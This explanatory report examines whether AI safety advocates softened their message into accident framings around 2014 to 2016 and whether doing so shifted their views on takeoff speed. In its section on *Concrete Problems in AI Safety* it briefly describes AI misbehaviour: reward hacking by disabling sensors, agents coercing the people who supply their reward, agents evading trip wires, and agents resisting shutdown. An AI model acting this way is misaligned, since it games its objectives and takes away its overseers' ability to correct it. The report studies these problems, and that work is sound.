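# Respectability and gradual framings in AI safety outreach to academics and governments

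## What is being asked, and the ideas it depends on

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. From about 2014, people in the field tried to win over government officials and academics in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Both groups mostly found the subject outlandish. Some advocates talked to them about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many others talked about accidents, in which a badly specified or badly trained system does harm that nobody intended. This accident framing made AI safety sound like ordinary engineering, similar to preventing bridge failures. It also seemed to fit a future in which AI improves gradually and people fix faults as they appear.

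This raises the suspicion that advocates chose the accident framing because it sounded respectable, then repeated it for so long that they came to believe the gradual picture that went with it. Judging whether this happened requires some terms, most of them about speed.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, gives his three cases. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time and set its end point at a machine vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Barnett notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that some people would prefer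 to measure it by the work needed to align the systems (to make them do what their builders intend), though that is harder to measure than time.

Bostrom's argument about speed rests on a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the fraction, is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance, the bottom, is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow in two stages. Near-human AI would first attract money and talent. Then the system would reach a point he called crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself, and each improvement would speed up the next in a feedback loop known as the intelligence explosion. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, since a capable system could read the whole internet and its owners could buy more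 hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

The reading-group notes break this argument into ten steps, and their author did not think it held. The doubtful step requires that rapid progress before crossover either is already explosive or means that crossover is close. The notes use Google to show how far off crossover can be. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves about 0.05% of its working time, which creates a feedback loop too small to notice.

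### How explosive a "slow" takeoff is

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Takeoff counts as slow if the world economy completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expected the slow case and remarked that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed. The test filled a gap, because the criteria for saying a takeoff had occurred were generally ambiguous. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, made that observation when it listed the test alongside Bostrom's three cases.

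"Slow" is a misleading word for growth that passes this test. World output has lately grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. Christiano gave a simple model of the run-up in a reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post critical of the test. In his model, AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The figures below add to his model the assumptions that human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, and that AI output catches up with it in year 4.

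| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 101% |

World output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before it doubles in a single year, so this is a slow takeoff. An official looking at the statistics in year 1 would see 6% growth, which many developing countries have reached. Four years later the economy is more than four times as large, an increase that would take about half a century at 3% annual growth.

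The example is also close to the border between slow and fast takeoff. In this model, if AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, an equally smooth curve counts as fast. Christiano said in the same reply that he had raised his odds of a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for worlds near the border, and his odds of an abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. His odds of a fast takeoff therefore rose while his belief in continuous progress, if anything, grew stronger, which could mislead anyone tracing how opinions changed over these years.

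Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, disliked the test for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange between the two, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that a machine consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. But he thought output was a poor indicator because regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI out of much of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around them. If he is right, AI's abilities could increase rapidly while economic growth stayed about the same.

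The meanings of the labels have also changed. Christiano's slow takeoff happens over years, which makes it a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme. A reader who compares a 2014 text predicting "fast or moderate" with a 2018 text predicting "slow" will therefore overestimate how much opinion changed. The rest of this report distinguishes only two cases. A fast takeoff takes days to months, with little warning from weaker systems. A slow takeoff takes years, and weaker systems transform the world first.

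### Speed, timelines and danger

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances after that. Bostrom kept the two apart by asking how long the transition would take "if and when" human-level AI came. Any combination is possible. Someone might expect human-level AI within five years and slow progress from there, or expect it only after eighty years, followed by a takeoff that lasts a weekend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for the first combination (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human breadth). It argues in part that the two are related, with a slow takeoff more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late.

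Takeoff speed alone doesn't determine how badly things turn out. A slow takeoff has an advantage, which a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates with jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers today find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. They might be able to keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every vulnerability before the system first ran. A slow takeoff can still end in disaster, because several developers may each have powerful systems at once, some of them badly aligned, and the safe systems would then have to hold their own against the others. A fast takeoff could avoid catastrophe if the developers got the system's goals right beforehand.

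People outside the field tend to miss these distinctions. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably hear "slow takeoff" as a claim about long timelines, and that this mistake will have real-world consequences. An official who hears the phrase may well conclude that the problem is distant and manageable, though the speaker has claimed neither.

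### The climate of 2014 to 2016

Bostrom's book gave the worry about superintelligence its standard academic form. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents the book's main thesis as the claim that a superintelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that human extinction is a plausible default result. Two of the supporting premises are that such a machine could take control of any resource on earth, and that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent system might have almost any goal.

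Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed by warnings of catastrophe. One was Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu. In 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contrasted him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both given such warnings. Ng said he saw no realistic path to catastrophe from the systems he was then working on. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. He made the same comparison about killer robots at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng granted such robots might be possible some day, and that he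 did expect automation to take people's jobs.

Ng's joke is about timelines. In it, he treats the problem as too far off to work on, but does not address how fast AI would advance once it reached human level. An advocate could therefore have gotten a hearing from Ng by finding a problem that already existed, without giving up a belief in fast takeoff.

The same attitude appeared at four public symposia on AI that the White House held in the summer of 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, watched all of them. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled researchers who were "very adamant" that the talks should cover only short-term issues, and who did not want to think about superintelligence. But when they described their own work, they raised control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought mattered just as much for advanced systems.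 Conn had a stake in that conclusion, but Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had attended one of the symposia, said he had seen the same thing there and in many other conversations about AI. This overlap offered an obvious way to bring up long-term risk.

### Three claims

The suspicion about respectability consists of three claims: that advocates chose their framings by audience, that those framings implied gradual progress, and that using them changed what the advocates believed. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

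Advocates plausibly fitted their words to their audience, as nearly everybody who speaks in public does. This is called strategic framing, which means choosing what to stress or leave out by its expected effect on the listener. An advocate who thinks an audience will tolerate only a few strange claims has a clear motive for it. The best evidence would be a private message or planning document from the time in which a writer says that a topic had to go because reviewers would not take it seriously. Evidence that one person wrote about superintelligence for insiders and about faulty robots for academics in the same year would be nearly as strong. Signs that an author worried about ordinary faults before there was anyone to impress would count against the claim. Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known outreach paper of 2016, gave such an account in Conn's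 podcast. He said his interest began with speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speech and terribly on other accents. He was promoting the paper at the time, which weakens the testimony a little. The larger difficulty is that published texts seldom show why a topic was left out. A researcher who omits superintelligence because nobody can run experiments on it will write the same page as one who omits it from embarrassment.

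The claim that these framings implied gradual progress needs evidence, because an accident framing need not imply anything about takeoff speed. Amodei's speech recogniser fails because its training data were too narrow, and this is true whether superintelligence later arrives over a decade or over a weekend. The central accident in these discussions, a system that pursues a badly written goal to the letter, is also the central accident in the fast-takeoff story. Amodei's examples immediately reminded Baum of the genie who grants exactly the wish you made. In the same conversation, Amodei said that AI systems were advancing very quickly and that the stakes rose with their power, which hardly suggests gradual change.

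So the claim needs its own support. This could come from passages in which outreach texts forecast slow or continuous progress, or from tests in which people who read an accident framing expect a slower takeoff than people who read something else. Such tests matter because a text can mislead by what it leaves out. A reader told that AI risk resembles ordinary engineering failure may reasonably infer that small failures will come first and that there will be time to learn from them. If the texts make no forecast and readers draw no such inference, the claim fails, however cautious the texts sound.

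The claim about belief is the hardest to establish. It depends on self-persuasion, in which people come to believe something because they have argued for it or voiced it to others. To show that this happened, one would want a record of what particular advocates thought about takeoff before they began their outreach and some years later, and a comparison group who did no outreach. Psychological experiments can show that self-persuasion happens, but not that it happened to these advocates. Two other explanations would also have to be ruled out. Advocates may have changed their minds because of arguments or what they saw AI systems do. Or the people who already expected gradual progress may have been the most willing to talk to academics about accidents, in which case their belief came before the framing.

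Gradual views existed before the outreach texts of 2016. A page of predictions about takeoff speed on Reducing Suffering, a website of essays on ethics, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2014 predicting a "semi-hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion that takes a few years and involves many people and institutions along the way. That is a slow takeoff as defined here, yet Goertzel described it in the language of explosions, with no sign of trying to sound respectable. The doubts in the reading-group notes also date from 2014. People who took up the gradual view later may still have persuaded themselves of it through outreach, but a slow-takeoff forecast from someone who also did outreach is, by itself, very weak evidence that the outreach produced it.

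## The theory of a limited weirdness budget

Advocates who soften what they say about AI often justify it with the idea from social psychology that people tolerate strangeness from those who have earned it, but only up to a point. In AI safety and related movements, this became known as a weirdness budget. If the idea is right, a researcher who sincerely fears superintelligence could sensibly talk to outsiders about faulty cleaning robots, and the talk would reveal little about the researcher's beliefs.

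### Idiosyncrasy credits

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed an early version of this theory in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). Psychologists at the time described leaders both as people who kept closely to their group's norms and as people free to change them. Hollander thought both descriptions were right, but at different times. A newcomer who does what the group expects, and is good at its work, builds up favourable impressions that he called idiosyncrasy credits. Later departures from the norms use them up. He measured the balance by how far a member can deviate before the group imposes sanctions. When it reaches zero, the group no longer sees the person as a member.

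Members earn credit through competence at the group's main activity, outside status and good company. A respected member loses less standing than a marginal one for the same offence. A person's credit is also separate in each group. Hollander's examples were an American of the 1950s who used up his credit with society at large by publicly espousing communism, and a student who lost his standing in a fraternity by growing a beard. By this logic, a good paper on neural networks would earn an AI safety advocate some tolerance from machine-learning researchers and almost none from a government minister.

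High standing also brings expectations. Hollander noted that a leader whom the group expects to innovate may lose status by avoiding risks. He also thought it quite likely that members must see a leader's wish to belong as strong and sincere. That is awkward for anyone who takes up mainstream machine learning mainly to get colleagues to take superintelligence seriously, since those colleagues may guess the reason.

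The 1958 paper is pure theory. Two years later, Hollander ran an experiment in which a planted confederate was very good at the group's task but broke its procedural rules. Groups followed the confederate's advice more readily if the rule-breaking came after a period of good behaviour. This supports the order of events in his theory, but breaking a procedural rule is very different from telling a profession that its work might kill everyone.

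Some people have more reason than others to worry about their weirdness budget. Phillips (2001), in the *American Journal of Sociology*, reviewed older studies that found the most conformity among people of middling status. High-status members feel secure enough to deviate and low-status members also feel free to defy convention, so the pressure is greatest on those who value their membership but aren't sure of it. In AI safety, that describes a doctoral student hoping for a career in machine learning much better than it describes Elon Musk, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic post to protect. Respectability pressure would therefore have fallen most heavily on people doing outreach from inside universities.

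### Hurford's advice

The idea reached a wide audience of advocates through a forum post by Peter Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, written for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, Hurford (2014) granted that strange ideas matter, since the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy were once strange. He gave three reasons why people resist them. People tend to reject a claim because it sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming (the absurdity heuristic). They are also less likely to believe what few others believe. And they let one impression of a person colour the rest (the halo effect), so one odd opinion makes a speaker's other opinions seem odd.

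The halo effect also works in reverse, so someone who is normal in most ways can get a hearing for one strange idea. Hurford's advice depends on this. He told readers to pick one cause and push it, because a person who asks friends to give away half their income, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet resistance on all four. They should choose the cause that does the most good, even if that means keeping quiet about another important one. He advised them to dress well, because unconventional clothes use up weirdness points too. He also recommended two sales techniques: starting with a small request and building up, or starting with a huge one and retreating to something modest.

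Two of his suggestions bear directly on AI. The first was to advocate "normal" policies that are almost as good as the strange ones. For example, an American who favours a universal basic income could campaign for a better earned income tax credit and looser zoning laws, which also help the poor but don't seem strange. The second was that effective altruism might separate some of its causes. It could leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit Yudkowsky co-founded, and say little about it in places like 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice service.

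So by November 2014 people close to AI safety were openly discussing the subject as damaging to their reputation. This is good evidence that the motive for strategic framing existed, but weaker evidence about the accident framing. Hurford suggested that some people talk less about AI risk, but he didn't tell those who worked on it to describe it as an engineering problem. A reader could reach that advice by combining his two suggestions and treating accidents as the normal cause that is almost as good as superintelligence, but Hurford doesn't do this in the post.

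He wrote at the start of the post that he was sceptical of the theory and that the evidence for it was not all that strong, and he asked for a proper literature review and some market research. In a comment in 2022 he said that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. He thought effective altruism had needed to look normal in 2014 because few people took it seriously, but that by 2022 it had enough credibility to be strange. He also thought its strangeness had brought attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm.

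An advocate can also seem less weird without changing the claim. *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, recommends using a more conventional form the stranger the content is. Gwern's main example is Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote about many of the same ideas. Bostrom wrote as an Oxford academic and largely escaped mockery, while Yudkowsky used parables and fan fiction and was mocked often. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two men differ in much besides prose style, and Gwern admits that the pattern may only show that readers dislike fringe topics. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows that a book on AI could include the alarming claims and still be respectable.

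### A worked example

Whether a softened claim is "almost as good" as the full one depends on what the speaker wants from the audience. Suppose an advocate addresses 100 machine-learning researchers. The full claim is that AI may come to far exceed human ability and could then kill everyone. The softened claim is that AI systems often do harmful things their designers didn't intend, and that the field should learn to make them robust. The numbers below are invented.

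| Out of 100 listeners | Full claim | Softened claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | 40 | 90 |
| Accept what they hear | 12 | 60 |
| Understand and believe that catastrophe is a serious possibility | 10 | 6 |

Of the twelve people who accept the full claim, two misunderstand it, perhaps by imagining robots that hate people. Of the sixty who accept the softened claim, six work out the full claim for themselves. The other fifty-four agree with everything they heard but don't know what the speaker is afraid of.

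Assume that everyone who accepts either claim will support research on robustness. An advocate who wants that research should soften, and will get five times the support. An advocate who wants people to believe in the danger of catastrophe should speak plainly, and will convince ten people instead of six. Someone who wants both has to decide how much each is worth. If a believer in catastrophe is worth *k* extra supporters of robustness research, then:

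Value of the full claim = 12 + 10*k*

Value of the softened claim = 60 + 6*k*

The two are equal when *k* is 12. Below that the advocate should soften, and above it the full claim is better.

A sensible value for *k* depends partly on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems fail first in ways that resemble later, larger failures, so sixty people working on today's faults may be what is needed. In a fast takeoff, little of what they learn may carry over, and the ten who understood the problem matter far more. An advocate who already expected a slow takeoff would therefore have a good reason, unrelated to respectability, to talk about accidents.

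The fifty-four are also a problem if they settle on remedies that wouldn't work on more capable systems. Someone who worries that recommendation algorithms misbehave might ask companies to keep a simple chronological feed as a fallback. That would help with a bad feed, but not with a system that can stop people from switching it off.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result. If follow-up conversations persuade more than ten of the sixty to accept the full claim, softening does better on both counts, which is the reasoning behind starting with a small request. If listeners instead feel deceived when they hear the rest, the sixty could quickly become fewer. Nobody in 2014 had measured any of these quantities for AI, so advocates on both sides were guessing.

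### Objections to the budget

Many readers of Hurford's post disputed the word "set" in its title. One pointed out that people can choose to spend more points if they accept getting less attention, which is sometimes worthwhile. Others said the supply can grow, as Hollander had argued. Hurford agreed that people can earn points, and he limited his thesis to advocacy. If AI safety advocates can earn points by softening their message, they should stop softening it once they have earned enough, and someone who spoke of accidents in 2016 should be speaking of extinction after a few years of respectable work. If advocates gained standing but still spoke only of accidents, a temporary shortage of points can't explain why.

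An idea can also become less weird without any effort from the person holding it. About two years after Hurford's post, one reader reported that basic income, which Hurford had used as an example of a policy to trade for something more normal, had become much more mainstream. Finland was planning a trial, and 64% of Europeans in an April 2016 survey said they would vote for it. An advocate who had dropped the subject in 2014 to save weirdness points would have misjudged how soon it would become more acceptable.

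A more basic objection is that some listeners like strangeness. Several commenters argued that a new and radical idea needs a few unusually open and influential supporters more than it needs many ordinary ones. One named Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk. Another described listeners who hear one surprising claim, find it well supported, and then trust the speaker more and come back for more. In the example, the twelve who accept the full claim may include the person who pays for the research. Hurford replied that famous people can afford to be odd and that his advice was for everyone else. This didn't really answer the objection, which was about whom an unknown advocate should try to attract.

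Weirdness budgets also differ by audience. One man wrote that he occasionally wore a dress in public, and that this seemed to raise his standing with the progressives who were most likely to listen to him. Another reader could talk about open borders with students without losing much standing, but couldn't mention cryonics to his Christian friends. An AI safety advocate likewise has reason to stress superintelligence with Silicon Valley donors and accidents with academic reviewers. If one person wrote both kinds of text, that wouldn't show which the person believed, or whether either was false.

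"Weird" also covers several different complaints. A commenter distinguished between seeming unserious, forming beliefs in an untrustworthy way, and making unrealistic demands. Hurford called this analysis reasonable and said it was worth replacing his own with it. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars shows why the distinction is useful. He was complaining that the problem was too remote to work on, and dressing more formally or writing in a drier style would not have addressed that objection.

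The most serious objection is that advocates may mislead themselves. A commenter warned that if people lose track of what is true while making their ideas palatable, their advocacy may become useless or harmful. Another version of the objection was that people who care a lot about being normal are rarely the best judges of truth. The budget theory assumes that what advocates say doesn't change what they believe, but neither Hurford's post nor Hollander's paper establishes this. If the assumption is false, advocates would end up persuading themselves of what they say.

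### The case for bluntness

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, drew the opposite conclusion in 2022. He thought there were already many good introductions to AI risk, in every style and for every audience. In his view, slow-moving information held the field back. It moved slowly because people were nervous about whether their private thoughts lay inside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public without losing standing. Machine-learning researchers who become worried usually don't announce it. Colleagues might think the worry strange or take it as an attack on the field, and scientists have no established custom of forecasting distant technology. Worried researchers therefore hear little from one another. Softened speech makes this worse because it confirms that the subject is dangerous to discuss. Bensinger also suspected that talk of gradual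 progress appealed to researchers partly because it sounded sane. His remedy was for everyone to say what they thought, bluntly and often.

He borrowed his main example from Yudkowsky. In 2014 Stephen Hawking wrote a sober essay about the risk from advanced AI, but on Yudkowsky's account it didn't end the silence around the topic. Then Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book and said offhand that AI was like "summoning the demon". Journalists rushed to treat this as a gaffe and found that nobody would back them up. Hawking's obvious care had signalled that the topic required care, while Musk showed that a person could mention it carelessly without serious consequences.

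The example fits the budget theory at least as well. Musk could blurt it out because he was rich, famous and well regarded, and Yudkowsky himself gave Musk's reputation as part of the reason the gaffe didn't stick. A graduate student who said the same thing at a conference would have had much less reputation to draw on. It is also unclear whether the remark swayed the people AI safety most needed to persuade. Ng had heard the warnings from both Musk and Hawking, and he kept making his joke about Mars for at least another year. The press and the research community were different audiences, and success with one may have made it harder to persuade the other.

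Bluntness has better support in experiments on how minorities influence majorities, which the French psychologist Serge Moscovici began as a reply to standard conformity research. *Active Minorities and Social Influence* (Russ, 1987) describes the best-known experiment, from 1969. Participants judged the colour of blue slides alongside two actors who called them green. When the actors said "green" every time, the real participants said it on 8.42% of trials, compared with 0.25% in groups without actors. When the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%, which was not significantly different from no influence. In a follow-up test, 37 of 40 participants who had heard the consistent minority called blue discs green more often than the control group did, which suggests that some who had not gone along in public had shifted anyway.

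Bensinger's theory would predict that a minority that never wavers changes more minds than it appears to. An older experiment that Russ describes also fits the theory. Solomon Asch had a single actor give wrong answers in front of sixteen people, who laughed at him or ignored him. When two actors did the same, nobody laughed, and the group took them much more seriously. If this carries over, the first candid researcher in a department faces most of the ridicule and dismissal, and the second faces far less.

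But later experiments limit the lesson. Moscovici and a colleague had an actor answer "colour" for every drawing and displayed his answers on a large board. His influence fell in the second half of the session, apparently because his answers no longer seemed related to the drawings. In another experiment, actors said "green" or "green-blue" depending on each slide's brightness. They had more influence than actors who always said "green", and participants found them more trustworthy and confident. Actors who always said "green-blue", a milder claim, did about as well. A consistent message can therefore be moderate, and it helps if the speaker visibly responds to evidence. An advocate who repeats the same warning regardless of what AI systems do might lose influence, like the actor who always answered "colour".

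Russ tested extremity with mock juries. Each had four or five real participants and one actor, who argued for an award of damages either close to the others' figure or far from it. Moderate dissenters had the most influence when the verdict had to be unanimous and the least when a majority was enough, with extreme dissenters in between under both rules. One plausible explanation is that people accommodate a modest disagreement when they need the dissenter's vote and ignore it when they don't. AI safety advocates had no vote that machine-learning researchers or officials needed, so this result suggests that a mild message could have been the easiest to disregard. However, a single experiment about insurance damages is weak evidence.

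Compromise and the choice of speaker also matter. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes an experiment in which a lone dissenter who moved part of the way towards the majority drew the majority towards him. It also reports a 1982 study in which straight speakers arguing for gay rights influenced a straight majority more than gay speakers did. Similarly, a respected machine-learning professor could probably state the full claim to colleagues and lose fewer of them than a philosopher would. That would raise the values in the first column of the worked example without softening the claim.

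### Radical flanks

Blunt advocates may also help or hurt cautious ones. One commenter on Hurford's post argued that vegans make vegetarians look less strange, and that people who demand a total ban on smoking do the same for those who only want it banned indoors. On this view, a radical who persuades nobody still helps by making moderates seem reasonable. Another commenter thought provocative campaigns had badly damaged the animal rights cause. Sociologists study both possibilities as radical flank effects.

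The research gives some support to each. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations grew as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in 2022 in experiments that used descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. People who read about a radical faction gave more support to the moderate one, which seemed less extreme by comparison. Earlier experiments, some by two of the same researchers, had found that extreme tactics reduced public support for the groups that used them.

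It is risky to apply these results to AI because the benefit in the 2022 experiments came from radical tactics, such as property destruction, and not from a radical agenda. From 2014 to 2016, the blunt wing of AI safety wrote essays rather than staging disruptive protests, and it differed from the cautious wing almost entirely in what it claimed. The contrast also depends on an audience that can tell the factions apart. A busy official who had heard only that some people feared killer robots might well have put MIRI and a university robustness group in the same category.

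Even where the effect occurs, it helps the moderate message. More people would accept that AI systems need to be robust, but few more would believe in catastrophe. Cautious advocates would then benefit most from blunt colleagues if they visibly kept their distance from them. So when a paper on AI accidents pointedly disowns talk of superintelligence, its author may think such talk is nonsense, or may agree with it and want to seem moderate by contrast.

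## What the published documents said and left out

The suspicion that advocates softened their message can be partly checked against what they published. In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which proposed five problems for machine learning researchers to work on and presented all five as ways an AI system could cause an accident. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano, who later proposed the test for slow takeoff, was at Berkeley. Two years later, Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still ranked the paper among the most important writings on the subject.

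### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other errors in building the system. An objective function is the formula that scores what a system does, and training pushes the system towards high scores. The researchers sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

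| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
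| The objective is right but the training is poor | Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the training is poor | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

The examples are homely, but the problems are hard. To save the vase, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

Reward = points for cleaning − *d*(state of the room now, state of the room at the start)

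Here *d* measures how different the two states are. The robot has a reason to prevent every change, including changes people make, since a colleague who moves a chair also increases *d*. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That works until the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box, when doing nothing may be dangerous.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings. An existing measure called empowerment counts, in bits, how precisely an agent can control what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it counts as a single bit, and the penalty would be small despite the harm the robot could do.

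Several passages in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describe worries familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the vocabulary of machine learning. The paper warns that an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm a person who helps supply its reward. It suggests planting a deliberate weakness as a trip wire to expose an agent that cheats, but adds that a sufficiently capable agent might see through it. It also mentions the problem of agents that stop people from shutting them down.

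### The extreme scenarios

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains early on why it uses a cleaning robot as an example. Public discussion of accidents had mostly concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. The authors thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative, imprecise discussion, a complaint they credited to earlier critics, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They thought it was usually most productive to discuss practical issues with current techniques.

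They had good reason to expect resistance to the alternative. That October, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

The main text of *Concrete Problems* never mentions human extinction, takeoff or an intelligence explosion. The word "superintelligent" occurs twice, both times in descriptions of what other people discuss. The second is in a short paragraph on the "Futurist Community", which covers MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that Bostrom directed. The paragraph distances the paper from MIRI's work, which it describes as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. It also says that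 the paper's own research should help with many possible risks, "both short- and long-term", which would include the risks that concerned the futurists.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described small accidents as "a very concrete threat", since machine learning might soon control industrial processes and health systems. It called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge", but said it was prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful. Readers already worried about extinction would have seen that "larger accidents" might include it, but other readers could have pictured an accident at a chemical plant.

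### Whether the paper forecasts gradual progress

The paper does not forecast gradual progress. It gives no dates or growth rates and does not discuss what would happen after AI reached human level. Every definition and proposed experiment could stay the same if the paper also predicted that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in a week. That prediction would make the advice to concentrate on current techniques look weaker, but the paper does not base this advice on a schedule.

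The paper comes closest to implying gradual progress in its expectation that the five problems will become more important "as AI capabilities advance". That expectation doesn't depend on how quickly AI advances, so a believer in fast takeoff such as Yudkowsky could agree with it. The paper also assumes that research on today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones, which fits better with a slow takeoff but doesn't require one.

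The authors also rejected the most reassuring version of gradualism, in which engineers simply fix faults as they appear. They granted that developers could correct reward hacking in simple systems, such as a broken ad-placement system that a company replaces after losing some revenue. But they expected the problem to become more severe as agents grew more complicated and acted over longer periods. Similarly, they said ad hoc fixes had handled many current safety problems, but the trend towards full autonomy called for a unified approach. They gave complexity and autonomy as their reasons and did not mention speed.

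The text is therefore compatible with gradual progress, and its recommendations lean slightly towards that view, but it neither asserts nor strictly implies that progress will be gradual. At least one reader took something else from it. Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of course notes on the paper, begins with a superintelligent machine that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paper clips. The notes say that many people find such ideas closer to science fiction than science, then present the paper as being about safety problems in systems that exist today. The lecturer seems to have concluded that the paper was about something other than superintelligence, which is a larger mistake than expecting a slow takeoff. One set of lecture notes can't show how common that reading was.

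### The launch announcements

The two companies involved each announced the paper. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), was harsher about earlier work than the paper had been. Olah called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and considered it essential to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research. But he also described the five problems as long-term research questions that were "minor issues today" and would matter for future systems. Readers of his post could not reasonably have thought that office robots and vases were the main concern.

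Christiano and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the other announcement, OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016). They defined preventing accidents as making sure that AI systems do what people actually want. That definition covers harm of any size, but the harms in their examples were small. They asked how an agent could learn without "executing catastrophic actions" and illustrated this with an agent that falls off a ledge.

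They also observed that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Andrew Ng shared that doubt, and a list of experiments answered it more directly than a longer argument about superintelligence would have. The accident framing was therefore useful in practice, apart from being respectable, although the two advantages are hard to tell apart when the audience respects problems it can run experiments on.

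### What advocates had written in 2015

The Future of Life Institute had made an even milder appeal in January 2015. Its open letter, which came out of a conference on the future of AI, called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding potential pitfalls. The letter eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures, but almost anyone could agree with it, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many signers feared a catastrophe.

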